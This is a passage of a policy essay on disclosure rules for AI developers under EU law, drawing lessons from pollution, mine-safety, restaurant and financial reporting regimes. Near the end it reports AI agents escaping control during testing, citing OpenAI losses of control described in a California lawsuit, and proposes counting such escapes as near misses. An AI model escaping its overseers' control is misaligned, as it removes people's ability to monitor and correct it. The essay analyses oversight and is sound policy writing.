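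Otherwise the regulator is the main reader, and Graham's conditions apply to the AI Office. It must be able to act on what it reads, and developers must respond. The EU's duties to reduce risk resemble the refinery rule, but that rule also set a numerical threshold for action. Under the Code of Practice, developers set their own limits, so an official who reads a worrying report may have to argue about whether anything needs fixing.

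Measurement is harder for AI than for anything the older laws covered. Benzene has the same chemical structure at every refinery, and an inspector can check a mine against a written standard. Two competent teams can test the same model for dangerous abilities and reach different answers because one asked better questions. A developer that reports only its own tests is in a similar position to the chemical plants, which could follow an approved method and still be wrong by a factor of 100. Like the surgeons, it can also be selective and choose tests on which its model is likely to look safe.

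Some evidence doesn't depend on the developer, such as outside tests of a model's safeguards or the accounts of companies that an AI agent has attacked. Graham notes that the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires large online platforms to assess their risks, undergo independent audits and give regulators access to their algorithms. A similar audit requirement for AI developers would address one weakness of the pollution reports, but an auditor who uses the developer's own tests would repeat the developer's mistakes. The change in lead reporting suggests that precise rules on how to measure are also worth having.

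Because there are so few AI developers, a regulator can get to know five companies far better than it could know thousands of restaurants, and investors can keep track of them without a letter grade. But customers have few alternatives if every leading developer has similar weaknesses. Researchers will also struggle to measure the law's effect. The mine study covered 151 companies and had a comparison group of owners who didn't have to report, and researchers studying AI developers will have neither a sample that large nor a similar comparison group.

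The evidence is even weaker because the worst harms are rare. Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, and even that was too few to settle an argument about restaurant grades. Suppose a disclosure law halves the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would be 82 per cent without the law (0.98¹⁰) and 90 per cent with it (0.99¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe are likely either way, so they would be very weak evidence of whether the law had worked.

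Researchers will therefore have to count smaller events that happen more often, as the mine study did with citations. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control during testing, which California described in its lawsuit, are an obvious candidate. A developer that runs more tests or watches its agents more closely will find more escapes, so a fairer measure would be escapes per thousand test runs under the same monitoring, much as the mine study measured citations against hours of inspection. Researchers would also have to check whether fewer small escapes mean a lower risk of a large one, as Christensen and colleagues did by checking injuries as well as citations.

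Older disclosure laws also had time to improve. Graham describes how American financial reporting began in 1933 and 1934 without standard formats or coverage of railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called it "a modest first installment". Accountants, auditors and rating agencies gradually came to have an interest in making it work, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. Investors who lost their savings in one crisis could still benefit from better rules before the next. Regulators trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can't count on being able to learn from one, so they will have to learn from near misses.
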